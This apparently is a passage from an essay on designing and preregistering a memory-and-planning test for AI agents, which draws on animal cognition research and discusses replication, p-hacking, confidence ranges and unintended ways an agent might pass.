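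*Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* (Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton, 2021) treats replication as taking a new sample. This view is useful for testing agents because people can easily rerun the same code and call it a replication. Rerunning the same model in the same 60 worlds gives a new sample only of the randomness in its responses. To check whether the result extends to other worlds, an experimenter has to generate new ones.

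Animal researchers have also formed collaborations between laboratories to get larger and more varied samples. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* describes two of these, ManyPrimates and ManyBirds. AI researchers can get a large sample on their own, but their experiments cost so little that they can try hundreds of versions in an afternoon and publish only one, which is a different problem.

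In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none at all or the reverse. She recommends preregistration, which means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Contrary to researchers who consider this pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, she argues that it is more necessary then, because nothing else discourages researchers from searching for a version that works. This seems right, although a researcher could still search first and then preregister the version that worked. Her template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand.

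For the battery test, the registered plan should include the program that generates the worlds, the exact prompts and notices, the model version, the limit on notes and the pass marks. It should also include the table of predictions and the settings of the simulated learners, so that nobody can adjust a rival explanation after seeing the results. The plan could count it as a wrong choice if an agent declines to send the crate or gives an unreadable answer. Otherwise, researchers might drop these cases, much as some animal studies lose subjects that will not take part. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring programs before data collection, and kept the original plan on record if researchers later found a mistake in it.

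A stricter approach is to choose a model that doesn't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose developing an experiment on current models, registering it, and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two tasks with no real effect. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in roughly 73% of cases. They then registered their own experiment, and six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on the new model.

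If the registered plan for the battery test is public, the next model's training data might include it. The researchers could date the plan and keep it sealed until the runs are finished, and generate the actual worlds only after the model is released.

### What a pass or a fail would mean

An agent passes if it reaches the pass mark with its own notes, changes its choices as predicted when given the opposite notes and the second notice, and succeeds only about a third of the time without notes. It should also solve nearly every world when the facts are in view. The experimenter could then conclude that this agent, including its notes and software, uses information recorded earlier to prepare for an expected shortage in worlds of this kind. If the agent still succeeded much more than a third of the time without notes, something else in the worlds would be revealing the answer, and the other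 results would not count until someone found it.

A pass would be better evidence of planning than of episodic-like memory, because the agent needs to know only how it last found each shelf. A note such as "Veck currently stocked" would be enough, even without any record of the visit. To test memory of the visit itself, the experimenter could ask another copy of the agent an unexpected question, such as which station had a bare shelf on the day the rainfall records contained a duplicated page. To answer, the agent would need to have recorded both details and the connection between them.

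When the agent fails with its own notes, the notes and the other conditions help to identify the cause. If the agent succeeds with the facts in view but never wrote down the state of the shelves, it failed to record what it needed. That may have been reasonable, since it had only 50 words and a different job to do. If the notes contain the right information, the agent either did not retrieve it or did not use it. The experimenter can show the relevant notes to another copy of the agent to find out which.

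A low score also doesn't show that the ability is absent. An agent that is right in 24 of 60 worlds misses the pass mark, but its true success rate could plausibly be from 29% to 53%. Animal researchers often overlook this uncertainty. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 84% of titles mentioning a non-significant result presented it as no effect. Researchers testing the agent should report the range, and run more worlds if the difference between 29% and 53% matters to them.

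The agent could still pass in some unintended ways. It might learn to associate "change" in the notice with stocked stations and "stay" with bare ones, though using several wordings would make this less likely. It might also prepare two actions in advance, one for each notice, but it would have to guess that the crate and the notices were coming. A model that recognised the jay experiment might deliberately record the shelves. It would still need its own notes to choose correctly, but the recording would no longer be incidental.

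The offer of the crate is a harder problem, because it prompts the agent to think about future visits. An agent could pass and still never prepare for anything without such a prompt. To check, the experimenter could leave the crate in the depot's inventory, among 20 other items the agent is free to send, and give the agent an unrelated job there. An agent that looked up the crate and sent it to Veck without being asked would show more initiative than the main test requires. But many capable agents would probably leave the crate alone, either because they did not think ahead or because they had learned not to move other people's supplies without permission.

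Burden argues that the point of evaluating an AI system is to predict what it will do elsewhere. The battery test should be judged by that standard too. Researchers could give several agents with different test scores a longer job that required them to reserve equipment or save files before losing access to them. If the scores did not predict which agents prepared well, the test would be measuring something too narrow to be of much use.
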